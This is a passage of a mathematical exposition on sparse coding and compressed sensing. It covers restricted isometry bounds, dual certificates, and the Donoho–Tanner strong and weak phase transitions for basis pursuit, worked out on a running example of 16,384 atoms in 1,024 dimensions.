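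Haviv and Regev use the fact that the full Fourier matrix preserves lengths exactly. The restricted isometry property then requires that, for every sparse x, the average of the squared entries of the transformed vector over d random positions is close to the average over all n positions. They approximate each transformed vector by averages of a few columns, which leaves finitely many cases. They use a sequence of nets because a single net would be too wasteful. Coarse nets with few members capture the largest entries, where accuracy matters most, and finer nets capture the small ones, where a larger relative error does little harm. The theorem also holds for other matrices with orthonormal rows whose entries are all of order 1/√n, such as Hadamard matrices.

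A dictionary can also depart from the Gaussian model by having independent atoms whose coordinates depend on each other. *Restricted isometry property of matrices with independent columns and neighborly polytopes by random sampling* (Adamczak, Litvak and colleagues, 2009) covers atoms drawn from any log-concave distribution with identity covariance, such as the uniform distribution on a suitably positioned convex body. Basis pursuit then recovers all k-sparse codes for k up to order d/log²(n/d), which is one logarithmic factor smaller than in the Gaussian case. The atoms must all have nearly equal length, which is unavoidable because δ₁ measures how much the lengths vary.

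### What the bound gives for 16,384 atoms

The growth rate d/log(n/k) omits constants, and for d = 1,024 the constants matter more than the rate. With the constants of Baraniuk and colleagues, their union bound guarantees uniqueness only at k = 1. For basis pursuit to recover codes exactly at k = 10 with 16,384 atoms, the same bound would require about 43,000 dimensions, more than the number of atoms.

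For Gaussian matrices, a sharper calculation avoids nets. For m Gaussian atoms with entries of variance 1/d, the average smallest singular value is at least 1 − √(m/d) and the average largest is at most 1 + √(m/d). Each singular value passes its bound by more than t with probability at most e^(−dt²/2). To control all supports of size m = 2k at once, the exponent dt²/2 must exceed the logarithm of the number of supports.

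For uniqueness, the smallest singular value must stay above zero, so t can be at most 1 − √(2k/d). At k = 23 there are about e^313 supports of 46 atoms. The largest allowed t is 0.788, which gives an exponent of 318 and a total failure probability of about 1 per cent. At k = 24 the logarithm of the number of supports exceeds the exponent, so the bound no longer guarantees uniqueness. The guaranteed margin is close to zero at k = 23 but useful at k = 10, where the vectors produced by any two codes lie at least 0.3 times as far apart as the codes themselves.

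For basis pursuit, the same calculation gives δ₂ ≤ 0.53 and δ₄ ≤ 0.76 if the failure probability is ignored. Only the first is below 1/√2, so Cai and Zhang's theorem applies at k = 1 but not at k = 2. This is partly because of the scale of the matrix. The upper limit on the eigenvalues is further from 1 than the lower limit, and basis pursuit returns the same code when W and h are multiplied by the same constant. Shrinking both by about 8 per cent makes the two limits equally far from 1 and extends the guarantee to k = 3, with a failure probability below 1 per cent. Coherence already guarantees k = 3 for a Gaussian dictionary of this size.

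The advantage of the restricted isometry property appears only when both dimensions grow. The table gives the largest k that each method guarantees, at the example's size and at sixteen times that size.

| Guarantee | d = 1,024, n = 16,384 | d = 16,384, n = 262,144 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, Gaussian dictionary | 3 | about 10 |
| Coherence, best possible dictionary | 17 | 66 |
| Basis pursuit from δ_2k < 1/√2, Gaussian, rescaled | 3 | 51 |
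| Uniqueness from the smallest singular value, Gaussian | 23 | 369 |

The last two rows grow about sixteenfold, in proportion to d. The coherence rows grow three- to fourfold.

The starting point is low because the guarantee for basis pursuit allows the singular values to deviate from 1 by at most √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 in total. The term √(2k/d) takes up part of this deviation, and even without it the exponent dt²/2 could be at most 88 when d = 1,024. The exponent has to exceed the logarithm of the number of supports, which rises by about 17 for each active atom at these small values of k. The largest possible exponent is proportional to d, and the increase per atom depends only on n/k, so the growth rate is right, but 1,024 dimensions are enough for only three atoms.

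The union bound also overestimates the probability of failure, because it adds up the failure probabilities of supports that share most of their atoms as if they never failed together. The singular-value estimate is itself loose for small sets of atoms. For pairs, the resulting bound is δ₂ ≤ 0.53, whereas the unit-length Gaussian dictionary has δ₂ = μ ≈ 0.18.

An experiment by Davenport and colleagues illustrates the gap in practice. They used codes with k = 13 active atoms out of n = 2,048 and drew a new Gaussian matrix and random code for each of 100 trials. About 90 coordinates were enough for exact recovery in every trial. Even with rescaling, the singular-value calculation requires about 2,700 coordinates at the same k and n, again more than the number of atoms. The comparison favours the experiment because it tested one random code per matrix, while the bound covers every code. Davenport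 and colleagues caution that recovering a signal does not prove the restricted isometry property, although failing to recover one would disprove it.

Better estimates of δ_2k could not close the whole gap, because some supports are badly conditioned. For any atom w₁ of the Gaussian dictionary, the 99 atoms that overlap it most have overlaps of about three standard deviations, or 0.095 each, and the squares add up to about 0.91. After flipping signs so that all the overlaps are positive, we can combine these atoms using a unit-length code whose coefficients are proportional to the overlaps. The resulting vector has squared length about 1.9 and inner product about 0.95 with w₁. The two-by-two matrix of inner products for this vector and w₁ has eigenvalues of about 2.5 and 0.4, so δ₁₀₀ is at least about 0.73 however the dictionary is rescaled. The condition δ_2k < 1/√2 therefore fails at k =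 50 for this dictionary. One bad support among the roughly 10²⁶³ sets of 100 atoms is enough to make the condition fail, but a code drawn at random is very unlikely to use that support.

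## Guarantees for every code and guarantees for a given code

A theorem about every k-sparse code has to cover codes that use badly conditioned sets of atoms, however rare those codes are. Many theorems avoid this requirement by giving a weaker guarantee. Ayaz and Rauhut (2010), in *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices*, distinguish the two kinds of guarantee. *Uniform recovery* means that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code with the same randomly drawn dictionary. *Non-uniform recovery* means that basis pursuit recovers one given code for most draws of the dictionary. The few dictionaries that fail may differ from code to code, so in principle every dictionary could fail on some code.

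### What is random and what is fixed

Either the dictionary or the code can be random, and the promise can cover all codes or only most of them.

| Dictionary | Codes | What the guarantee promises | Results of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every code | Most draws of W work for all k-sparse codes at once | Restricted isometry of random matrices; strong threshold |
| Random | One given code | Most draws of W work for this code | The proof below; weak threshold |
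| Fixed | Random | This W works for most codes | Theorems on random supports; thresholded linear maps |
| Fixed | Every code | This W works for all k-sparse codes | Spark and coherence; explicit matrices with restricted isometry |

Donoho and Tanner computed the strong and weak thresholds for basis pursuit with Gaussian dictionaries. Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues prove in *Living on the Edge* (2013) that basis pursuit switches sharply from failure to success on a given code as the number of dimensions grows. For a fixed dictionary, Barg and colleagues choose the k active positions uniformly at random and each sign by a fair coin flip, and they require near-isometry only for most supports.

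The results on full spark divide in the same way. Uniqueness up to k = 512 holds for every code, while Baron and colleagues' count of k + 1 measurements holds for a given code.

### The dual certificate

To prove that basis pursuit recovers a given code x with support S, it is enough to show that the active atoms are linearly independent and to find a vector v in d dimensions called a *dual certificate*. Its inner product with each active atom must equal the sign of that atom's coefficient, and its inner product with every inactive atom must lie strictly between −1 and 1.

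Suppose that v has these properties and that y is another code for h. Since h = Wx = Wy, the inner product h·v can be written in two ways:

|x₁| + … + |xₙ| = h·v = y₁(w₁·v) + … + yₙ(wₙ·v) ≤ |y₁| + … + |yₙ|.

The inequality is strict if y uses any atom outside S. If y uses only atoms in S, then y = x because those atoms are independent. So x alone has the smallest sum of absolute values. Ayaz and Rauhut credit this criterion to J. J. Fuchs for real codes and to Tropp for complex ones.

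In the colour example, the vector v = (1, 0) is a certificate for dark red. Its inner product is 1 with red and −1/2 with both green and blue. The same point's second code uses negative amounts of green and blue, so a certificate for it must have inner product −1 with both atoms. The only such vector is v = (2, 0), but its inner product with red is 2, so it is not a valid certificate. The second code cannot have one because the code dark red has a smaller ℓ1 norm.

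The conditions on v do not depend on the sizes of the coefficients, so basis pursuit recovers either all codes with a given support and sign pattern or none of them.

### A given code and a Gaussian dictionary

Fix a code x with k active atoms, and only then draw W with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d. Many vectors have the required inner products with the active atoms. The standard choice, which Candès and Recht (2011), in *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models*, also use, is the shortest of them:

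v = W_S(W_SᵀW_S)⁻¹s,

where s lists the k signs. This v depends only on the active atoms, and the inactive atoms are independent of those. Once v is known, the inner product of v with any inactive atom is therefore a normal variable with mean zero and variance ‖v‖²/d.

Rotating the k code coordinates does not change the distribution of W_S, so to find the length of v we may replace s by the vector (√k, 0, …, 0). Then ‖v‖² = k/r², where r is the distance from one Gaussian atom to the span of k − 1 others. The quantity d·r² is a sum of d − k + 1 squared standard normals, so it is usually close to d − k + 1. An inactive atom's inner product with v is therefore typically about √(k/(d − k + 1)) in size.

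A standard normal variable exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most e^(−t²/2). For one inactive atom, the probability of an inner product of at least 1 in absolute value is thus at most the average of e^(−dr²/(2k)). The formula for this average under a chi-squared distribution gives

(1 + 1/k)^(−(d − k + 1)/2).

There are n − k inactive atoms, and adding up their probabilities bounds the chance that the certificate fails:

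P(failure) ≤ (n − k)(1 + 1/k)^(−(d − k + 1)/2).

For large k the power is close to e^(−(d − k)/(2k)), so the bound drops below 1 when d exceeds roughly 2k ln n + k.

Candès and Recht reach the same condition by treating an unusually long v as a separate case. They prove that d ≥ 2βk ln n + k suffices for any β > 1, with a failure probability of at most 2n^(−f), where f depends on β and k and approaches β − 1 as k grows. Bandeira and colleagues use a cruder bound on ‖v‖, based on a restricted isometry constant of 1/3, and get a larger requirement of about 6k ln(2n) instead of 2k ln n. Ayaz and Rauhut point out that the constant 2 matches the limit Donoho and Tanner found when k is a vanishing fraction of n.

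### How many active atoms this allows

With n = 16,384, ln n is 9.70, and 2k ln n + k equals 1,020 at k = 50. The condition is just met in 1,024 dimensions, but the probability bounds are weak. Candès and Recht's bound on the failure probability exceeds 1 at k = 50, so it guarantees nothing, and falls to about 2 per cent at k = 30. Using the exact normal tail in place of the inequality gives a tighter bound. The table shows the expected number of inactive atoms that violate the certificate, which is also an upper bound on the probability that basis pursuit fails.

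| Active atoms k | Typical inner product of v with an inactive atom | Expected number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.00000004 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.0002 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 1.1 |

Basis pursuit thus recovers a given code with probability at least 82 per cent if it has 50 active atoms, and above 99 per cent if it has 39. Basis pursuit may still succeed when the condition is violated, because a different v might work. Candès and Recht quote a better bound from other work, 2k ln(n/k) + 5k/4 dimensions, which would allow k = 87.

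These figures assume Gaussian atoms. For entries ±1 with equal probability, Candès and Recht obtain the same leading constant as n grows, as do Ayaz and Rauhut, but this result is of little use at practical sizes. At a failure probability of 1 per cent, Ayaz and Rauhut's explicit condition for such matrices gives a nontrivial guarantee only when n is above about 10⁷⁵.

### Where the saving comes from

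The same certificate can also prove a uniform guarantee, and comparing the two proofs isolates the effect of covering every code. Recovery depends only on the support and the signs, so the uniform proof has finitely many cases, about 10¹⁶¹ at k = 50. The natural logarithm of that number is about 371. The proof for a given code has one case and 16,334 inactive atoms to control, and the natural logarithm of 16,334 is 9.7.

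Adding up the failure probabilities over all supports and sign patterns gives a guarantee for every code up to k = 6. At k = 6 there are about 10²⁴ cases, each failing with probability about 10⁻³¹. At k = 7 the sum exceeds 1 and no longer gives a guarantee. For the same kind of dictionary, the same method therefore covers every code with up to 6 active atoms, or a given code with up to about 50.

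For this size of dictionary, the guarantee of k = 6 is better than the k = 3 that the restricted isometry property gave for basis pursuit, but it grows more slowly with d. The exponent in the certificate's failure probability is about d/(2k), and it must exceed a term from the sum over supports that grows like k ln(n/k). This limits k to the order of √(d/log n), so the uniform version of the argument is again subject to the square-root limit. At d = 16,384 and n = 262,144, it guarantees k = 26, while restricted isometry, whose failure exponent is proportional to d, guarantees k = 51.

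A guarantee for a code fixed in advance can fail for a code chosen after inspecting the dictionary. For any atom w₁ of the Gaussian dictionary, one can put the support on the 12 atoms that overlap it most and choose signs that make all the overlaps add up. The inner product of w₁ with the certificate v is then about 1.2, so the certificate fails. For a code fixed in advance with k = 12, the typical inner product is 0.11, and the chance of any violation is below 10⁻¹⁴. The proof does not apply to the chosen code because its active atoms are not independent of w₁.

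Conditioning is also easier to control on a single support. A given set of 50 atoms has singular values between roughly 0.78 and 1.22. Candès and Plan (2010) call this *local isometry* in *A Probabilistic and RIPless Theory of Compressed Sensing* and use it to build a theory that applies well beyond Gaussian matrices. The theory assumes that the rows of W are drawn independently from a distribution whose coordinates are uncorrelated and never very large. For d randomly chosen rows of a Fourier matrix, basis pursuit recovers a given code once d is of order k log n. The best uniform bound for these matrices, by Haviv and Regev, is larger by a factor of log² k.

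The atoms of a Fourier matrix share the same random rows, so v is not independent of the inactive atoms. Candès and Plan therefore use a certificate that only needs to be approximately right, and build it with David Gross's *golfing scheme*. They divide the rows into blocks, use the first to produce a rough v, and use each later block to correct the remaining error in the signs. Every block is independent of the error left by the earlier ones, so the error shrinks by a constant factor or more at each step. Their result also covers noisy measurements, with an error bound for a given code that is within a factor of order log² n of the one that restricted isometry would give. They stress that this bound does not extend to all codes at once for one matrix.

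### One dictionary and many inputs

A trained network has one dictionary and encounters many inputs, whereas the theorem fixes one code and varies the dictionary. An averaging argument connects the two. Draw codes from any distribution, independently of W, and suppose that each code with at most k active atoms fails with probability at most ε over the draw of W. Then the probability of failure over W and x together is also at most ε. Let φ(W) be the share of codes on which a particular dictionary fails. Its average over W is at most ε, and a nonnegative quantity with average ε exceeds t with probability at most ε/t, so

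P(φ(W) > t) ≤ ε/t.

With k = 30, ε is about 0.0002, so fewer than 2 per cent of Gaussian dictionaries fail on more than 1 per cent of the codes. This holds even when the distribution of codes is highly structured, with features that cluster or exclude each other, because the bound on ε applies to every support and sign pattern.

A guarantee for a given code can extend to a finite list of codes. Suppose a network processes a million inputs whose codes each have at most 20 active atoms. The expected number of failures for a random dictionary is about 0.04, so basis pursuit recovers all million codes with probability at least 95 per cent. This result lies between the two kinds of guarantee, because it covers every code on the list but the list must be fixed before W is drawn.

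Training violates that condition, since it fits W to the inputs, and a trained W is not a Gaussian draw in the first place. A statement that is true of most Gaussian dictionaries may therefore be false of a trained one, and a single atom can make the difference. Replace one atom of a Gaussian dictionary by

w₃ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2,

where w₁ and w₂ are nearly orthogonal, so that w₃ has length close to one. Whenever features 1 and 2 are active with the same sign, basis pursuit can replace equal amounts of both by √2 times that amount of w₃. This lowers the ℓ1 norm, so it never recovers such a code, whatever other features are active. In the certificate, inner products of 1 with w₁ and w₂ force an inner product of √2 with w₃.

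For supports drawn uniformly with k = 30, features 1 and 2 are active with the same sign in fewer than 2 codes per million. But if they are active together with the same sign on a tenth of a network's inputs, basis pursuit fails on at least a tenth of the inputs. A network could have such a dictionary if it uses separate directions for two features and their combination.

The certificate doesn't require a random W. Given W and a code, we can compute v by solving one linear system with k unknowns, then test it with n inner products. If v passes, basis pursuit recovers every code with the same support and signs. But a trained network doesn't give us W or the true codes.

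## Donoho–Tanner phase transitions

In the running example, the shortest dual certificate shows that basis pursuit recovers a given code up to about k = 50, but it leaves larger k undecided. David Donoho and Jared Tanner instead studied the faces of a polytope and computed the k at which recovery with a large Gaussian dictionary starts to fail. With d = 1,024 and n = 16,384, basis pursuit recovers a typical code up to about k = 168 and every code up to about k = 44.

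### From codes to faces

The codes whose coefficients have absolute values summing to at most 1 form a solid in n dimensions called the *cross-polytope*. Its 2n corners are the codes with one coefficient equal to 1 or −1 and the rest zero. For n = 2 it is a square standing on one corner, and for n = 3 an octahedron. Any k corners, no two of them opposite, span a face of dimension k − 1. Each such face corresponds to one support of k atoms with one choice of signs, so each support has 2^k faces. A code scaled to have ℓ1 norm 1 lies inside the face that matches its support and signs.

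The dictionary W maps the cross-polytope to a polytope P in d dimensions, the smallest convex solid that contains the atoms and their negatives. A vector h lies in P exactly when some code for h has ℓ1 norm at most 1. Basis pursuit is therefore equivalent to scaling P up or down until its boundary touches h.

Basis pursuit recovers codes with a given support and sign pattern exactly when this map sends the matching face of the cross-polytope to a face of P. In that case, each point of the image face has only one code with ℓ1 norm 1 or less, and basis pursuit returns it. Otherwise, the face maps into the interior of P, each of its points has another code with a smaller norm, and basis pursuit returns the wrong code.

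The dual certificate describes the same event. A certificate v defines the plane of points u with v·u = 1. The active atoms, multiplied by the signs of their coefficients, lie on this plane, and all other atoms and their negatives lie strictly on the side that contains the origin. The plane therefore touches P exactly in the face spanned by these signed atoms.

### An octahedron flattened into a hexagon

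In the colour example, n = 3 and d = 2, so W projects an octahedron onto the plane. Red, green and blue point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and their negatives at 180, 300 and 60 degrees. These six points form a regular hexagon. Each corner of the octahedron maps to a different corner of the hexagon, so basis pursuit recovers every code with one active atom.

The octahedron has twelve edges and the hexagon has six. Going round the hexagon, the corners are red, minus blue, green, minus red, blue and minus green, so each side joins two colours with opposite signs. The octahedron's edge from green to blue is one of the six that do not become sides. Its midpoint, half of green plus half of blue, lands inside the hexagon at (−1/2, 0). The midpoint's code has ℓ1 norm 1, but minus one half of red gives the same point with norm 1/2. Basis pursuit therefore recovers a two-colour code when the signs differ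 and fails when they agree.

Half of the edges survive, so basis pursuit recovers half of the two-atom patterns. Donoho and Tanner (2009) state the general lemma in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*. For any fixed dictionary in general position, the fraction of patterns of a given size that basis pursuit recovers equals the number of faces of P of the corresponding dimension divided by the number of such faces in the cross-polytope.

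The earlier example of four atoms in three dimensions, with w₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, separates failure of basis pursuit from failure of uniqueness. There P is an octahedron with a low pyramid on each of two opposite sides. It keeps 18 of the 24 edges of the four-dimensional cross-polytope. The six missing edges would join w₄ to the negative of a coordinate atom, or −w₄ to a coordinate atom. Take the code aw₄ − bw₃ with a much larger than b > 0. Since −w₃ = w₁ + w₂ − √3w₄, the same vector equals

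bw₁ + bw₂ + (a − √3b)w₄,

whose ℓ1 norm is about a + 0.27b instead of a + b. Basis pursuit returns this code with three atoms, although the vector has only one code with two.

### Neighborliness

A guarantee for every code requires that no face of a given size disappears. A polytope in which every corner has an opposite corner is *k-neighborly* if any k of its corners, no two of them opposite, span a face. Kruschel and Lorenz (2013), in *Computing and Analyzing Recoverable Supports for Sparse Reconstruction*, state Donoho's theorem that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code if and only if P has all 2n corners and is k-neighborly. The hexagon is 1-neighborly but not 2-neighborly.

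They also report a limit that applies to every dictionary, random or designed. When d is larger than 2 and n is at least d + 2, basis pursuit can recover all k-sparse codes only if k ≤ (d + 1)/3. For d = 1,024, the largest such k is 341. All k-sparse codes can be unique for k up to 512, so when k is between 342 and 512, a dictionary may have only unique codes, but basis pursuit will fail to recover some of them.

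In 1,024 dimensions, with overwhelming probability, all 16,384 random atoms and their negatives are corners of P, and the line segment between any two corners that are not opposite runs along the surface. In three dimensions, by contrast, most points in a large random set lie inside the convex hull of the others, and a segment between two corners usually passes through the interior.

### Strong and weak thresholds

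Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting Faces of Randomly-Projected Polytopes When the Projection Radically Lowers Dimension*, study how many faces of a polytope survive random projection when d, n and k grow in fixed proportion. They plot the sparsity ratio k/d against the undersampling ratio d/n. For Gaussian dictionaries, two curves divide this plot.

Below the *strong threshold*, the expected number of missing faces tends to zero, so every code can be recovered with probability approaching one. Below the *weak threshold*, the expected fraction of missing faces tends to zero, but above it the fraction may not. If W is Gaussian, all faces of the same dimension are equally likely to survive, so the expected surviving fraction is also the probability of recovering a given code.

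The number of missing faces can be enormous even when their fraction is negligible. At k = 100 in the running example, there are about 10²⁹³ supports with signs. Under the growth rates that Donoho and Tanner use, more than 10²⁵⁰ of these are expected to fail, but they make up fewer than one in 10²⁵.

Their calculation starts from an exact formula for the expected number of missing faces, due to Affentranger and Schneider and to Vershik and Sporyshev. The formula sums over faces of the cross-polytope that have more than d dimensions. Each term multiplies a count of faces by the angle that the larger face occupies as seen from the smaller one, and by the angle of outward directions at the larger face. As n grows, the count grows exponentially and the angles shrink exponentially. The strong threshold is the value of k/d at which the two balance. At the weak threshold, the number of missing faces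 grows at the same exponential rate as the total number of faces.

At d/n = 1/2, Donoho and Tanner give a weak threshold of k/d = 0.3848 and a strong threshold of 0.0894. Recomputing the strong threshold from their exponents gives the same value to four decimals. The formula based on statistical dimension, derived below, gives a weak threshold of 0.3857, and the small difference is probably due to numerical accuracy.

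When d/n is small, the thresholds approach simple expressions:

weak: k/d ≈ 1/(2 ln(n/d)), strong: k/d ≈ 1/(2e ln(n/(d√π))).

In the limit, a typical code can therefore have e ≈ 2.7 times as many active atoms as a guarantee covering all codes permits. A typical code with k active atoms needs about 2k ln(n/d) dimensions. These expressions also hold when n grows faster than linearly in d, as long as ln n stays small compared with d.

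At d/n = 1/16 the limiting expressions are still inaccurate. They give k = 185 for the weak threshold and 86 for the strong one, whereas the full calculation gives 168 and 44. Donoho and Tanner note that the strong threshold approaches its limiting form slowly. As d/n approaches 1, the weak threshold approaches k/d = 1 but the strong threshold approaches only 0.1685, so even when the dictionary has barely more atoms than dimensions, recovery of every k-sparse code is guaranteed only for k up to about d/6.

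### Nonnegative coefficients

If the coefficients cannot be negative, we can ignore the negatives of the atoms. The relevant codes have nonnegative entries that sum to 1, and they form a *simplex*, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. For the three colours, the simplex is a triangle, which W maps to a triangle in the plane, and its three edges map to the edges of the image. When negative coefficients were allowed, the edge from green to blue fell inside the hexagon only because minus red lay beyond it.

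Recovery minimises the sum of the coefficients over all nonnegative codes for h. Donoho and Tanner find higher thresholds for nonnegative codes. The table gives the sparsity ratio k/d at each threshold, with the values at d/n = 1/16 recomputed from their formulas and the statistical dimension.

| | Signed, weak | Signed, strong | Nonnegative, weak | Nonnegative, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k/d at d/n = 1/2 | 0.385 | 0.089 | 0.558 | 0.134 |
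| k/d at d/n = 1/16 | 0.164 | 0.043 | 0.203 | 0.052 |
| k in the running example | 168 | 44 | 208 | 53 |

The advantage shrinks as d/n falls, because the weak thresholds have the same limiting form.

Minimising the sum is essential because, for a Gaussian dictionary of this shape, nonnegativity alone does not make the code unique. Donoho and Tanner (2008), in *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications*, compute the probability that a k-sparse nonnegative code is the only nonnegative code for its vector. It equals the probability of getting at least n − d heads in n − k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For k = 100 in the running example, that means at least 15,360 heads in 16,283 tosses, which is practically impossible. For large dimensions, the probability approaches one only when k is below 2d − n, so n must be smaller than 2d.

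The same coin-tossing formula applies to on–off codes. A Gaussian dictionary maps each of the 2ⁿ on–off codes to a different vector, but a convex search can't be restricted to on–off codes and has to use a looser condition, such as all coefficients lying between 0 and 1. When d exceeds n/2, the true code is typically the only list of coefficients that meets this condition and produces the same vector, while for smaller d it is typically one of many.

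### Statistical dimension

Face counting works well only for a few very symmetric polytopes. Amelunxen and colleagues locate the weak threshold with a shorter argument that also works for other convex methods.

Start from a code x with k active atoms and signs sᵢ. Moving from x in a direction z does not raise the ℓ1 norm, at least for a short distance, exactly when

the sum of |zᵢ| over inactive atoms ≤ −(the sum of sᵢzᵢ over active atoms).

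These directions form the *descent cone*. Basis pursuit recovers x if and only if no nonzero z in the cone satisfies Wz = 0. For a Gaussian W, the solutions of Wz = 0 form a randomly oriented subspace of dimension n − d. The problem is therefore to find the probability that a random subspace intersects a fixed cone at a nonzero point.

If the cone were a subspace of dimension m, a random subspace of dimension n − d would meet it only at zero when m ≤ d, and in a line or more otherwise. Amelunxen and colleagues show that cones behave in nearly the same way if m is replaced by the cone's *statistical dimension*. To define this, take a vector with n independent standard normal entries and project it onto the cone. The statistical dimension is the average squared length of the projection. For a subspace this is the ordinary dimension, and for the cone of all nonnegative vectors it is n/2. Basis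 pursuit goes from failing to succeeding as d increases past the statistical dimension of the descent cone.

We can compute it using the *polar cone*, because the projection of g onto a cone is as long as the distance from g to the polar cone. The polar cone contains all vectors at an angle of at least 90 degrees to every direction in the original cone. Here, those are the vectors that, for some number τ ≥ 0, have the entry τsᵢ at each active position and any entry from −τ to τ at each inactive position. When τ > 0, dividing such a vector by τ gives the same pattern as the inner products of the atoms with a dual certificate, except that a certificate's inner products with the inactive atoms must lie strictly between −1 and 1.

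For a fixed τ, the squared distance from g is easy to average. Each active position contributes (gᵢ − τsᵢ)², with average 1 + τ². Each inactive position contributes nothing if |gᵢ| is at most τ, and the squared excess (|gᵢ| − τ)² otherwise. The statistical dimension is then close to

D(k) = the minimum over τ ≥ 0 of k(1 + τ²) + (n − k)·E[(|g| − τ)₊²],

where g is now a single standard normal variable, E denotes the average, and (u)₊ is u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Increasing τ makes active atoms more expensive and inactive atoms cheaper. D(k) never falls below the true statistical dimension, and Amelunxen and colleagues prove that it exceeds it by at most 2√(n/k).

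Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives kτ = (n − k)·E[(|g| − τ)₊]. Substituting this back simplifies the minimum to

D(k) = k + (n − k)·P(|g| > τ).

So each active atom costs one dimension, and so does each inactive atom whose normal variable exceeds τ in absolute value.

### The threshold in the running example

For n = 16,384, D(k) equals 1,024 at k ≈ 168, with τ ≈ 1.937. A standard normal variable exceeds this τ in absolute value with probability 0.0528, so the 16,216 inactive atoms contribute about 856 dimensions and the active atoms contribute 168. The error bound 2√(n/k) is about 20 dimensions. Near the threshold, each additional active atom adds about 4.7 dimensions, so the true statistical dimension reaches 1,024 at some k between 168 and 172.

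Coherence certifies at most k = 17 at this size. For basis pursuit with a Gaussian dictionary, no proof can raise this limit much above 168, because the statistical dimension already accounts for every possible certificate. Almost every code remains unique up to k = 1,023, but at k = 300, for instance, basis pursuit typically returns a code with a smaller ℓ1 norm and more active atoms than the true one.

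When the dimensions are large, each threshold is a fraction of d that depends only on d/n, so at a fixed d/n the thresholds grow in proportion to d. With 262,144 atoms in 16,384 dimensions, the weak threshold is about 2,690 active atoms and the strong one about 710.

### How sharp the transition is

Amelunxen and colleagues prove that the transition occupies a range of dimensions of order √n. For a failure probability η, let a = √(8 ln(4/η)). Basis pursuit recovers a given code with probability at least 1 − η if d exceeds the statistical dimension by a√n, and with probability at most η if d falls short of it by the same amount. Donoho and Tanner's 2005 results showed that a non-negligible fraction of faces can disappear above the weak threshold, while this theorem shows that the probability of success drops almost to zero.

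The constants are too large to be useful at the example's size. For η = 1 per cent, the margin a√n is 886 dimensions out of 1,024, so the theorem guarantees success only for k up to about 14 and failure only for k of about 381 or more.

An exact formula allows a closer estimate. Stojnic (2016), in *Random linear systems with sparse solutions*, derives the failure probability at finite sizes from the faces of the cone of failing directions. To see what it involves, project a random normal vector onto the descent cone and record the dimension J of the face on which the projection lands. The average of J is the statistical dimension. The failure probability is

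2·[P(J = d + 1) + P(J = d + 3) + …],

which is approximately the probability that J exceeds d.

If fluctuations in τ are treated as small, J has a standard deviation of about 33 at k = 168 in the running example. With a normal approximation, the success probability is above 99 per cent at k = 150, about 95 per cent at k = 157, 50 per cent near k = 168 and 5 per cent at k = 180. These estimates are not proved bounds, but they agree with the shape of the transition that Donoho and Tanner measured in their 2009 experiments. The success rate there followed the tail of a normal distribution, and the width of the transition in k/d shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

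Amelunxen and colleagues also tested the location of the transition in experiments. For n = 100, they tried every combination of 1 to 100 dimensions and 1 to 100 active atoms, running 50 trials for each, with a random Gaussian matrix and a random code in each trial. The nonzero coefficients were 1 or −1 at random positions, and a trial succeeded if the solution lay within 10⁻⁵ of the true code. The curve predicted by the statistical dimension almost coincided with the points where half of the trials succeeded. Experiments by Donoho and Tanner with several kinds of non-Gaussian matrices produced nearly the same curve.

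### What remains open about the strong threshold

The statistical dimension concerns one code at a time, so it locates the weak threshold. The strong threshold, k = 44 in the example, comes from the 2005 calculation. This is far above k = 6, the largest sparsity at which earlier results guaranteed that basis pursuit recovers every code with a Gaussian dictionary of this size. The exponent changes quickly near the threshold. At k = 40 it gives an expected number of missing faces of roughly 10⁻²⁹, so random fluctuation should matter little at this size.

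Above the strong threshold, Donoho and Tanner show that the expected number of missing faces grows without bound. This doesn't imply that a typical dictionary loses any faces, because a small fraction of dictionaries could each lose enough to account for the whole average. With a typical dictionary, every code might therefore remain recoverable for k somewhat larger than 44.

Amelunxen and colleagues say it is an open question whether a sharp strong transition exists when k is proportional to d, and where it is located. An earlier paper by Stojnic improved Donoho's lower bound for some sparsity levels. Donoho and Tanner proved that strong thresholds exist when k is much smaller than d, and found exact formulas for them. Experiments cannot settle the proportional case because a test would have to cover every combination of support and sign pattern, and there are about 10¹⁴⁴ of these at k =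 44.

In error correction, the difference between the two thresholds matters when an opponent can choose the errors. Suppose a sender encodes 15,360 numbers as 16,384, some of which arrive with errors of arbitrary size. In a scheme that Donoho and Tanner describe, the receiver applies a random matrix W with 1,024 rows that maps every valid message to zero. The result is W times the list of errors, and basis pursuit recovers that list if it is sparse enough. If the positions and signs of the errors are random and independent of W, the scheme corrects about 150 errors with an estimated failure rate below 1 per cent. An opponent who knows both W and the message can choose errors that match a missing face, in which case the strong threshold guarantees correction of only about 44.

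## Which matrices follow the Gaussian transition curve

For a Gaussian dictionary, the solutions of Wz = 0 form a subspace that is equally likely to point in any direction. The derivation of the limit k ≈ 168 in the running example uses this symmetry. Matrices with ±1 entries and matrices made of selected rows of a Fourier matrix lack it, but in experiments both still follow the Gaussian curve, as do several non-random matrices. Dictionaries with near-duplicate atoms can deviate sharply from the curve.

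### Nearly three million linear programs

In their 2009 experiments, Donoho and Tanner compared Gaussian matrices with eight other kinds. Four had independent entries of −1, 0 and 1, or only −1 and 1, in various proportions. One had independent entries of 0 or 1. Two consisted of random rows of a Hadamard matrix or of a cosine version of the Fourier matrix. The last kind was "expander" matrices, in which one entry in fifteen is 1 and the rest are 0.

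Most tests used matrices with n = 200, 400 or 1,600 atoms. For each n, the tests varied d, and for each d they varied k across the range where the success rate falls from 95 to 5 per cent. Each combination had 200 trials for every non-Gaussian matrix type and 1,000 for Gaussian matrices, and each trial used a new random matrix and code. A trial succeeded if basis pursuit, or its nonnegative version, returned the true code to six digits. The study solved 2,948,000 linear programs, which took 6.8 years of processor time.

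For each of 16,984 combinations they computed a Z-score, the difference between the two success rates divided by its standard error. If a matrix behaved exactly like a Gaussian one, these scores would follow a standard normal distribution. Most lay between −2 and 2, but their averages drifted with d/n, which ruled out exact agreement at finite size. The drift shrank like 1/√n, and adding a term that persists at large n did not improve the fit.

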